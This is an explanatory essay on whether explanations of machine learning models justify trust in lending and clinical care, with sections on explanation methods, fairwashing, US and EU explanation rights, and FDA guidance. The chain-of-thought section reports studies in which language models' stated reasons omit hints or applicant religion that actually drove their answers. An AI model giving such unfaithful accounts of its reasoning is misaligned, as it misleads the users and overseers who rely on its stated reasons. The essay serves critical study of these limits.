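# Using explanations to decide whether to trust machine learning models in healthcare and finance, and the risk of false assurance

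## What an explanation of a model is, and when it is grounds for trust

Banks use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, and hospitals use them to help decide which patients need attention first. People often cannot follow how such a model works, so banks, hospitals and regulators ask for an explanation, which is an account of why the model gave a particular output. They then treat the explanation as evidence that the model deserves trust. Sometimes it is good evidence, but an explanation can look reasonable, and even be accurate, while the model treats one group of people worse than another.

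### What a predictive model takes in and puts out

A predictive model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past records. It takes facts about a person as inputs and returns a number. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A model could use those three inputs to estimate the probability that she will repay. The bank sets a cut-off, say 90%, and refuses her if the estimate falls below it.

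A patient risk score has the same form. It might take a patient's age, blood pressure and latest blood tests, and output the probability that the patient will develop a dangerous infection within the next day. The hospital chooses the probability at which staff get an alert.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write such a decision as a rule. The bank approves the loan if

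*p*(*x*) > *t*

where *x* stands for the facts the bank holds about the applicant, *p*(*x*) for the model's estimate that she will repay, and *t* for the cut-off. The facts may be false, and the model may estimate the probability badly. Even a good estimate from true facts leads to some wrong decisions, because an applicant with a high salary and little debt can still lose her job and default. In choosing the cut-off, the bank chooses how much of this risk to accept.

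### Interpretable models and black-box models

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. The usual example is a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. Günther and colleagues fitted one to German credit records. For applicants like the one in their example, the tree leads to a refusal if the applicant is under 26.5 years old, has no checking account and has savings below 100 marks. Anyone who reads that branch can see that age affects the decision and can question whether it should.

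A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. A model may be a black box to a patient but not to its developer, as Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. A simple model can also be hard to judge. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) note in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that a layperson may understand every step of a small decision tree for an expert task and still not know whether the steps are good ones.

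### Kinds of explanation

For a black-box model, people usually use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is built. Some post hoc methods describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The methods below explain a single output, which is what a refused applicant or a doctor treating a patient wants.

A feature attribution assigns each input a positive or negative contribution to one output. For the loan applicant, it might assign minus 15 percentage points to account balance and plus 4 to income. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates these contributions with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players.

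Another approach builds a simple stand-in model that imitates the black box. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, records the black box's output for each copy, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results. The weights then serve as a feature attribution. The stand-in only has to imitate the black box near that one applicant, and a bank can measure how closely the two agree there. This agreement is a form of faithfulness, which is how far an explanation matches what the model actually does. Afroogh and colleagues see a paradox in stand-ins, because a black box that a stand-in matched completely would in effect be an interpretable model and need no separate explanation. Their conclusion that a stand-in is always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness goes too far for a method like LIME.

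A saliency map is a feature attribution for images. On a chest X-ray it highlights the regions that most affected the model's output. A bright patch over one lung does not show whether the model responded to a shadow, the edge of the lung or a tube, so the doctor has to interpret it. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), quoted by Günther and colleagues, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam warn that this "interpretability gap" leaves it to humans "to decide what a given explanation might mean".

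A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the form in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of a loan applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 and would have been accepted on £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible and holds every other input constant. It describes only the model, so if a lender's model favoured people born under Capricorn, "you would have got the loan if you were a Capricorn" would be a correct counterfactual. It is also partial, and *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) argues that this can hide unfair bias. A woman told that she would have got the loan on €100,000 instead of €50,000 does not learn whether a man on €50,000 would have got it.

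Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write out reasons for their answers, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. This text is another output of the model and may not record the computation that produced the answer, even though it appears to. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful account: each step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, no critical cause may be missing, and the reasoning must be sound. The paper also reviews an experiment in which researchers inserted a suggested answer into the question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

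The same thing happens with loans. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of synthetic applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 inputs, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of responses cited religion as a reason. In one pair, the refusal described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. The effect is small, and the researchers present it as a lead for further audit, not as a finding of discrimination. Even so, a reader of the stated reasons would usually have missed the cause of the different decisions.

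*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes that such omissions make the reasons unfaithful. It argues that written reasons compress the underlying process, so a missing factor may mean that the account is incomplete rather than false. That is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it does not help a lender who wants to know whether religion affected a decision. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) offers more useful guidance, finding that written reasons are better for spotting bad answers than for certifying good ones.

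### Four questions, and the evidence that answers each

People need different evidence to judge whether the model is accurate, whether it is fair, whether a particular decision is right, and what the affected person can do, but they often expect one explanation to settle all four questions.

To find out whether a model is accurate, someone has to compare its predictions with what actually happened, using records that played no part in building it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation shows what the model does, but that the grounds for believing its outputs are how well they have matched real outcomes. The comparison is good evidence only if the test cases resemble the people the model will judge, the recorded outcomes are correct, and conditions have not changed much since. An explanation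 can still help people judge when to rely on a model. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time overall but more often for some groups of applicants. A loan officer could learn when to believe this model from an explanation that reveals the pattern, or from a breakdown of its errors by group.

**Is the model fair?** The main evidence is an outcome test, which compares the model's decisions and errors with real results for each group. The tester has to say which kind of fairness they are testing, because some common measures conflict. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites proofs that equal approval rates, equal error rates and equally reliable scores cannot all hold when the groups repay at different rates. It also argues that post hoc explanations cannot certify fairness.

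A model's reasons can differ between groups even when its decisions barely do. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small language models two versions of real mortgage applications, changing only the neighbourhood data. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0% of the same applications when the area was mostly White. Another, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions. But when it refused both versions, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-area version in 12 of 15 comparisons, a difference that a check of approval rates alone would have missed.

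Explanations are weaker evidence than they look about whether a particular decision is right. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan, and LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. That seems absurd to her, and it may well be a mistake in the model. But Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if her intuition is correct, the conflict shows only that the model errs somewhere near her case, and most models err somewhere. They name three kinds of evidence that can overturn the decision itself. The bank may have a fact about her wrong, she may have relevant evidence that the model has no input for, or other equally good models built in the same way may disagree about her. If 30 of 100 such models would approve her and 70 would refuse, at least 30 of them must be wrong about what her data warrant. She then has grounds to challenge the refusal, unless the bank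 can show that its own model is better than the rest.

A counterfactual explanation tells the affected person what change would lead to a different decision, but it has to be a change she can realistically make. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes an applicant who could qualify either by cutting debt and adding savings or by finding a better-paid job. Only she knows which is easier for her. The advice also has to hold when she reapplies. In Günther and colleagues' example, a bank suggests that a 32-year-old applicant raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she reapplies, but the counterfactual covered only an applicant of 32. She also assumes that saving even more could not hurt her application, which is not guaranteed with a complex model.

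### Trust, trustworthiness and false assurance

In Jacovi and colleagues' account, a person trusts a model when she believes it will meet some stated expectation and accepts the risk that it will not. The model is trustworthy if it can in fact meet that expectation. A person can therefore trust an untrustworthy model or distrust a trustworthy one. A model can also be trustworthy in one respect but not another. For example, a model that predicts loan repayment well may still discriminate by race.

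Trust in a model is warranted when people trust it because it is trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing this by making the model worse and seeing whether people's trust falls. If they trust the model because of its polished screen design, their trust won't fall.

Trust in a model can be warranted by its reasoning, as with a doctor who cites good studies, or by its record, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. An explanation can support the first kind of trust, but only if the reader understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches what she has grounds to expect of a good decision. Tests of the model's behaviour support the second. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) sets the goal as calibrated trust, which includes distrust of a model that deserves it, rather than simply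 more trust. An explanation therefore also succeeds when it exposes a fault that leads a hospital not to buy a model.

False assurance is the gap that opens when an explanation raises trust above what the model's behaviour justifies. Babic and colleagues, whom HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes, call the feeling behind it "ersatz understanding": the reader believes that she understands the black box better and does not. It can lead to over-reliance, which means following the model's output when it is wrong. False assurance arises by three routes:

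- The explanation does not match what the model does.
- The explanation matches the model but leaves out what matters, such as the effect of the applicant's sex.
- The explanation is accurate as far as it goes, and the reader draws more from it than it says.

False assurance can also be produced deliberately, through fairwashing, which means making an unfair model appear fair through the explanation given of it. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea and demonstrated it with LaundryML, a program that searches for simple lists of rules that imitate an unfair black box but score well on a chosen measure of fairness. On models trained with real-world data, it found rule lists that agreed closely with the black box and were considerably less unfair. A stand-in can copy the black box for most people and depart from it for some of those whom the black box treats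 badly, so a high overall score for faithfulness does not protect against fairwashing. Popoola and Sheppard regard fairwashing as a risk built into all post hoc explanation, not only a form of attack. A bank that tries several explanation methods and keeps the most reassuring result could fairwash its model without intending to deceive anyone.

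## The reasons lenders must give, and what an applicant can do with them

Lenders in the United States and the European Union owe an explanation to many of the people they turn down. The American duty is older. Congress added it in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending. The Senate committee that reported the bill expected three benefits. Applicants could correct a lender who had acted on false information. Those whose information was right could learn what was weak in their finances, such as heavy debts or a recent change of job. And lenders who knew they would have to give reasons would be less inclined to discriminate.

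Black-box models put the last benefit at particular risk. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) observes in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that a person who cannot tell why a system decided against her will find it hard to judge whether her racial origin played a part. The lender may not know either. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), several federal agencies warned that opacity makes it harder for developers and businesses to know whether a system is fair.

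### The notice a US lender must send

Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must send an adverse action notice, which either gives the reasons or tells the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender may not simply cite its internal standards or state that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score.

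The official interpretations of Regulation B apply these rules to scoring models. A lender may name only factors that the model scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because the applicant would find it odd. The interpretations set no limit on the number of reasons but advise that more than four are unlikely to help.

To find the principal reasons, the lender can compare the applicant with other people, one factor at a time. For each factor it calculates

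shortfall = average points of the comparison group − the applicant's points

and it names the factors with the largest shortfalls. The interpretations accept two comparison groups: applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and all applicants. The choice can change the answer. An applicant may trail the first group mainly on debt and the second mainly on length of credit history, so two lenders with the same model could lawfully send her different first reasons. A black-box model has no separate points for each factor, so a lender that uses one usually needs a feature attribution to supply them, and it again has to choose whom to compare her with.

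In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, interpreted the rules to mean that a lender could not excuse a vague notice by saying its model was too complex to understand. A footnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model. A lender that relied on them had to be able to validate the approximation, which might not be possible for less interpretable models. A second circular, in 2023, said that a lender could not choose the closest reason from the checklist on Regulation B's sample form if the true reason was something else. For example, if a model gave an applicant a lower score because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

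The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders must still give reasons, because the withdrawal did not change the statutes, Regulation B or its official interpretations, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out (NCLC, 2025). The bureau withdrew 67 documents at once and did not criticise the content of any of them, so a court can still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive. In practice, the withdrawal weakens enforcement, because the bureau announced that it would not prioritise action against firms that depart from withdrawn guidance. An applicant can still sue individually for her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

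In 2026 the CFPB also amended Regulation B. Among other changes, it removed the effects test, under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. Two organisations sued on 29 October 2026 over changes that, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, eliminated or narrowed three protections. The bureau's November 2025 proposal did not change the notice requirements.

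An applicant learns fairly little even from a correct notice. The official interpretations do not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the lender can give just "length of residence" as a reason. She then knows which factor mattered, but not how far she fell short or what would have been enough.

Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps her check the facts. When a consumer report, such as a credit history, contributes to a refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. If the lender got her rental history straight from her landlord, she can ask in writing what kind of information the lender used, but there is no reporting company to demand a copy from.

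Notices are a poor way to detect discrimination, because a reason can be true and specific and still be a proxy for a protected characteristic such as race. In mid-November 2026, PYMNTS reported a warning from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions. A notice that gave "length of employment" as the reason would meet the rules, but the applicant could not learn from it how that factor affects people of different races.

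A Massachusetts case involved both inadequate notices and a suspected proxy. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unfair effects, and that one model had used the average default rate of former students at the applicant's college. She said this input put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. She also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and had sent notices without accurate, specific reasons. Earnest settled, so no court tried the allegations. Even an accurate, specific notice could only have told an applicant that her college counted against her. Someone had to compare results across many applications to find out whether the input disadvantaged Black or Hispanic applicants.

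### European rights to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Article 22 permits them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, she can give her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved.

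It was long unclear whether these rights covered credit scores, because the agency that calculates a score is usually not the lender that acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to tell them.

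In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract that cost €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this duty, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation.

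The judgment gives applicants more than some national courts had allowed. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites earlier rulings from Amsterdam and Austria that required a company to disclose only the weights its model used across all cases. Such weights can mislead an individual applicant, since income may carry half the weight overall while a poor credit history decides her case.

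The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which is newer than the GDPR, deals specifically with loans. EU countries have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Unlike the GDPR's rule, it also covers cases in which a loan officer makes the final decision. The consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000.

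Górski objects that "logic", "significance" and "effects" remain vague. A lender could conclude that anything from a statement that it used AI to a full set of equations meets the duty. Only the *CK* judgment narrows that range. It rules out bare formulas, but it interprets similar wording in the GDPR, not the directive.

Commentators disagree about whether Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds anything for borrowers. The article entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Górski argues that it does not apply to credit scoring, because its third paragraph excludes cases where other EU law already provides this right, as the Consumer Credit Directive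 does.

The text of Article 86 supports a narrower exception. Its first paragraph covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk. Under its third paragraph, the article applies "only to the extent" that other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation. Górski's conclusion is therefore probably right for an ordinary consumer loan. But Article 86 could still help a mortgage applicant, because the directive doesn't cover her, and Article 22 of the GDPR may not either if a bank officer gives real weight to evidence besides the model's output.

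Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III. The proposal would not change the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, but it would postpone the provision that classifies credit scoring as high-risk. A lender could then argue that Article 86 does not yet cover credit scoring. Anyone who relies on the article needs to check the current dates in Article 113.

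### What an explanation can prove about a refusal

An applicant can use an explanation to seek approval next time, which researchers call recourse, or to challenge the refusal, which they call contestation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) stresses how much the two differ. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was sound and cooperates with the lender, while one who contests it suspects a mistake that the lender may prefer she not find.

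Freiesleben and colleagues examine how much the common explanation methods support a challenge. For each method, they imagine an explanation that contradicts a sensible rule of thumb. Besides counterfactuals and LIME, they consider Anchors, which finds a short list of conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision about similar applicants.

| Explanation | Rule of thumb it may contradict | Where the rule itself fails | What a contradiction proves if the rule holds |
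|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | People with almost identical records should get the same decision | A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old, only one of whom can legally borrow | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar record |
| LIME | A higher income, all else equal, should not lower the chance of approval | Very high incomes from volatile self-employment | The model's estimate is wrong for some similar record |
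| Anchors | A very high salary is enough for approval | A high salary with heavy debts or an unstable job history | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar record |

Suppose a bank refuses a woman who earns €30,000, and a counterfactual explanation shows that its model would have approved her at €30,100. If two applicants this similar deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be approving the hypothetical applicant, in which case refusing the real one was correct. A conflict with LIME proves even less, because the model's estimates may move in the wrong direction as income rises and still all fall on the correct side of the cut-off, so that no decision is wrong.

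These proofs are sound, but they concern whether an explanation is enough to overturn a decision, which is a high standard. Huang and Grote distinguish it from a lower standard, whether the information shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. A €100 difference that flips the outcome might well meet the lower standard, especially if the applicant can show that her monthly income varies by more than that. Under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, she can get a review on request without proving an error, but she needs the explanation to show the reviewer what to examine.

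To get the refusal reversed, the applicant needs one of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues identify, some of which are stronger than others.

An applicant has the strongest case against a refusal when the lender used false data. If the lender recorded the wrong income and its own model would approve her with the correct one, it can refuse her only by going against that model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose that lenders show applicants the data they used and let them try a limited number of alternative inputs. Errors can be hard to spot otherwise. For example, the lender may have collected public records about a different person with the same name.

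Facts outside the model are, in principle, good grounds for contesting a decision, because a decision should rest on all the available evidence. They are hard to use in practice because the bank has no model that includes the new fact. The applicant has to explain why it should change the estimate, and the two sides end up negotiating. She is most likely to succeed when the model is weak or its estimate for her is uncertain.

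Disagreement among equally good models is the most novel ground and the least conclusive. If a share *a* of those models would approve the applicant, her data are correct and the bank has no special reason to prefer its own model, then

probability that the decision is wrong ≥ min(*a*, 1 − *a*)

The smaller of the two shares can never exceed one half, so this result alone cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It is also oddly conservative. If 90 of 100 models would approve the applicant and the bank uses one of the other ten, the formula guarantees only that the chance of error is at least 10%, because it does not depend on the majority being right. That is a reason for a person to review the refusal, but a weak reason to reverse it automatically.

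The reason the models disagree also matters. If their estimates all lie close to the cut-off, she is a borderline applicant, and another equally good model could easily have produced the opposite decision. If the estimates lie far apart, the training data contain too little information to judge someone like her, and the lender has good reason to ask her for more evidence.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to all of this evidence. Their case is good for data and additional facts, since Article 22 entitles a person to express her point of view and the regulation's preamble calls on companies to correct inaccuracies. It is weaker for disagreement among models, because the *CK* judgment requires an account of the procedure the company actually applied, and the company never used the other models. They also concede that building many models, opening them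 to queries and answering every submission would be costly and could expose trade secrets. They reply that a right to contest is empty without such evidence, and that a lender who cannot supply it should ask whether to automate the decision at all.

### Challenging a refusal as discriminatory

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out discrimination, where a counterfactual can be most powerful. In Huang and Grote's example, a job applicant named Kenji would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. A method that looks for the smallest change would report the experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should also be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, because a decision should not depend on race even if other changes would also have altered it.

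An explanation that supports recourse is usually useless for detecting discrimination, because evidence of discrimination mostly concerns things a person cannot change, such as race or age. A lender that gives only advice on what applicants can change may never generate the counterfactuals that would reveal discrimination. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, whom Huang and Grote cite, call selecting explanations to suit oneself "explanation hacking".

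A legal duty to disclose every relevant counterfactual would be difficult to meet. A model might still reject a candidate if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this. If each of *k* characteristics has one alternative value, there are 2^*k* − 1 combinations to check, or 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

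Even a complete set of counterfactual explanations could fail to reveal racial discrimination. Many lenders do not give their models race as an input, so an applicant cannot test whether changing it from Black to white would change the decision. Such a model passes every direct test on race even if it relies on a proxy such as home district or former college. The applicant would have to ask about the proxy, then show that it stands in for race and that the lender lacks a good enough business reason to use it. Huang and Grote describe a similar burden in the real case of Kyle Behm, whom employers turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. Showing that a better test result would have got him an interview would help his case, but he also had to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered the result and that the disorder did not affect his work. He had past job reports to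 support the last point.

An applicant can use the counterfactual to start an individual claim, but it does not measure how a model treats a group. A model may discriminate against an individual even if its approval rates are similar for all groups, and it may disadvantage a group without harming every member.

### Explanation or justification

Górski objects to explanations for a different reason. A feature attribution describes how the model reached its output, but an applicant wants to know what entitles the bank to refuse her. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish how someone arrived at a conclusion from what supports it. Nobody expects a judge to publish a record of her brain activity, and a judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert has decided. On this view, a bank that relies on a credit agency's score must give the applicant more than the score.

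Górski argues that a lender owes the applicant a justification that sets out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual terms that apply, and argues from them to the refusal. Official guidance on the GDPR, which he quotes, similarly asks companies to state which categories of data they used and why these are pertinent, how they built the profile, why it is relevant and how it affected the decision. Without such a justification, he says, the right to an explanation becomes a "regulatory fiction". He draws on his earlier research with lawyers, who were unsure what to make of texts in which a program had highlighted the passages that most affected its output.

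He is right that a list of weights rarely helps anyone argue with a bank. Making the bank justify its decision also brings its policy into the open, so people can ask why a person's college should count at all. But a justification the bank writes afterward may not match what the model did, as the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues showed. Górski expects that language models could draft justifications for lenders, with logical rules to keep them consistent with how the scoring system works. Unless someone checks the drafts against the scoring model itself, this would easily produce false assurance. Regulation B is stricter because it requires lenders to give the actual reasons, however strange they look. An applicant needs both the actual reasons and an argument that they are good ones.

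### What applicants still gain

The best defence of explanations is that a modest one can help most applicants a great deal. They want to know whether the bank has its facts right and what would get them the loan, not to prove formal results about the model.

If a woman who has never missed a payment receives a notice giving missed payments as the main reason for refusal, she can see which entry in her credit history to check first, though the notice does not prove that the refusal was wrong. If she finds another person's debt there, she has the strongest kind of evidence for reversal. Huang and Grote call counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data. Whether an applicant can spot an error depends heavily on how the explanation is worded. "You would have got the loan on €5,000 more" does not show the income that the bank has on file, whereas an applicant who earns €40,000 will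 immediately notice the mistake in "You were refused on an income of €30,000". Neither wording reveals errors in inputs that the explanation does not mention, so the applicant should ask for the data as well as the reasons.

Many of the objections above matter less when an applicant uses an explanation for recourse. A person who wants approval from a particular bank needs to know how its model behaves, and whether the model is right matters little to her. If paying off a credit card would take her over the cut-off, advice to do so is good even if the model gives credit cards too much weight. The explanation must be faithful to the model, and she needs some assurance that the bank will still use the same model when she reapplies.

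The advice can still fail in practice, because counterfactuals usually treat the inputs as independent. A new job, for example, may raise an applicant's income but also shorten her record with her current employer. Huang and Grote describe a proposal by Karimi and colleagues to recommend actions instead of altered inputs, and to use a causal model to work out each action's further effects. The lender would then need to know how changes in one part of a person's finances affect the rest, which is much harder to learn than how the scoring model responds. The bank also has an interest in which advice it gives, because clearing debts probably makes a borrower more likely to repay, whereas moving a balance between accounts may raise her score without changing her risk of default.

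Huang and Grote, and Freiesleben and colleagues, both suggest letting applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model. One person could enter her correct income, another could test whether a smaller loan would pass, and a third could change only her home district. Each could then look for the evidence she needs for her own purpose, and the lender would no longer be the only one choosing which counterfactuals she sees.

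## Why hospitals and medical regulators ask for explanations

In a hospital, a doctor or nurse is usually the first to read a model's output and any explanation that comes with it. They do so before deciding how to treat a patient, whereas a refused borrower reads an explanation after the lender has decided. Hospital committees that choose which tools to buy also want explanations, as do the regulators who set the terms on which companies can sell those tools.

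### What clinicians and hospitals hope to get

A clinician mainly wants to check a single recommendation. Suppose a model puts a patient at high risk of a dangerous infection, and a feature attribution assigns most of the risk score to a low blood pressure reading. A nurse who knows that the cuff had slipped can retake the reading before anyone starts treatment. The explanation helps because she knows something that is not in the patient's record, and a list of inputs would be much less useful to her without that knowledge.

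For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed intensive care and emergency medicine staff, who wanted to see which inputs drove a model's output so that they could compare them with their own judgement. They also wanted to know when the model lacked something important, such as part of the patient's history. Ghassemi and colleagues consider it a false hope that current explanation methods can support such checks on individual patients.

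Doctors also ask for things other than explanations. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,183 US physicians for *Augmented Intelligence Research* (2025), and 47% ranked more oversight as the regulatory step that would most increase their trust in AI tools. The physicians also wanted a way to report problems, assurances about privacy, and tools that fit into their existing systems. Oversight means that someone else checks the model, and showing the doctor an explanation does not provide that check.

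Clinicians also hope that explanations will help them talk to patients. A patient who is asked to stay overnight will want to know why, and "your score was 0.8" is a poor answer. But the factors behind a model's score are not necessarily medical causes. If her score is high partly because she has been to hospital three times this year, those visits may only indicate a serious condition, which the doctor still has to explain. Hospitals have not settled whether to tell patients that a model was used. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) covers a debate on this between a hospital group's chief health information officer, a health company's chief executive and a cardiologist at a federal research agency.

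A third hope is that explanations will help defend a doctor if treatment goes wrong. Courts generally judge malpractice by whether a doctor acted as a competent colleague would have, and a record of the reasons she considered may help her show that she did. But the record can also hurt her if the model gave an absurd reason and she followed its recommendation anyway, because the patient's lawyer will ask why. Doctors do not want to carry this risk alone. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA issued a brief assigning separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations.

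Committees hope explanations will reveal faults before a tool reaches patients. An explanation might show that an infection model relies heavily on whether a doctor has already ordered a test for infection. Such a model could score well on past records and still be of little use, because it would mostly alert staff to infections they already suspected. To find this fault, a committee needs to know how the model behaves across many patients, what data it learned from and how well it performed elsewhere, because the reasons for one patient's score would not be enough.

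### Software that escapes device regulation

US law treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software that advises clinicians out of that category. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the agency's current guidance, sets out the four criteria that the software must meet:

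1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or offers her recommendations.
4. Its purpose includes letting her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

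The fourth criterion relies on clinicians, rather than a regulator, to review the basis for the software's recommendations and catch its mistakes. A developer whose software meets all four criteria does not have to show FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it.

She can do that more easily with some software than with others. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests a particular antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. If the software cites a treatment guideline, the doctor can look it up and see whether it fits her patient. If the suggestion comes from a black-box model trained on past records, she can read about those records and decide whether to trust the model in general, but she cannot retrace how it reached this suggestion.

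The FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion focus on background information. According to the National Law Review, developers should state the intended use and users, describe the inputs and the quality they need, and explain the methods, data sources, validation and limitations in plain language. The software should also show facts about the patient and other "knowns and unknowns" relevant to the recommendation, as the law firm Katten notes in *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. A developer could do all of this without providing a feature attribution. The guidance does not specifically address AI, as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

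FDA's current guidance, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January, is final but non-binding. It is more lenient than the agency's earlier position. An older FDA graphic listed risk scores among the outputs that made software a device. Now, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. FDA applies this policy to a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test.

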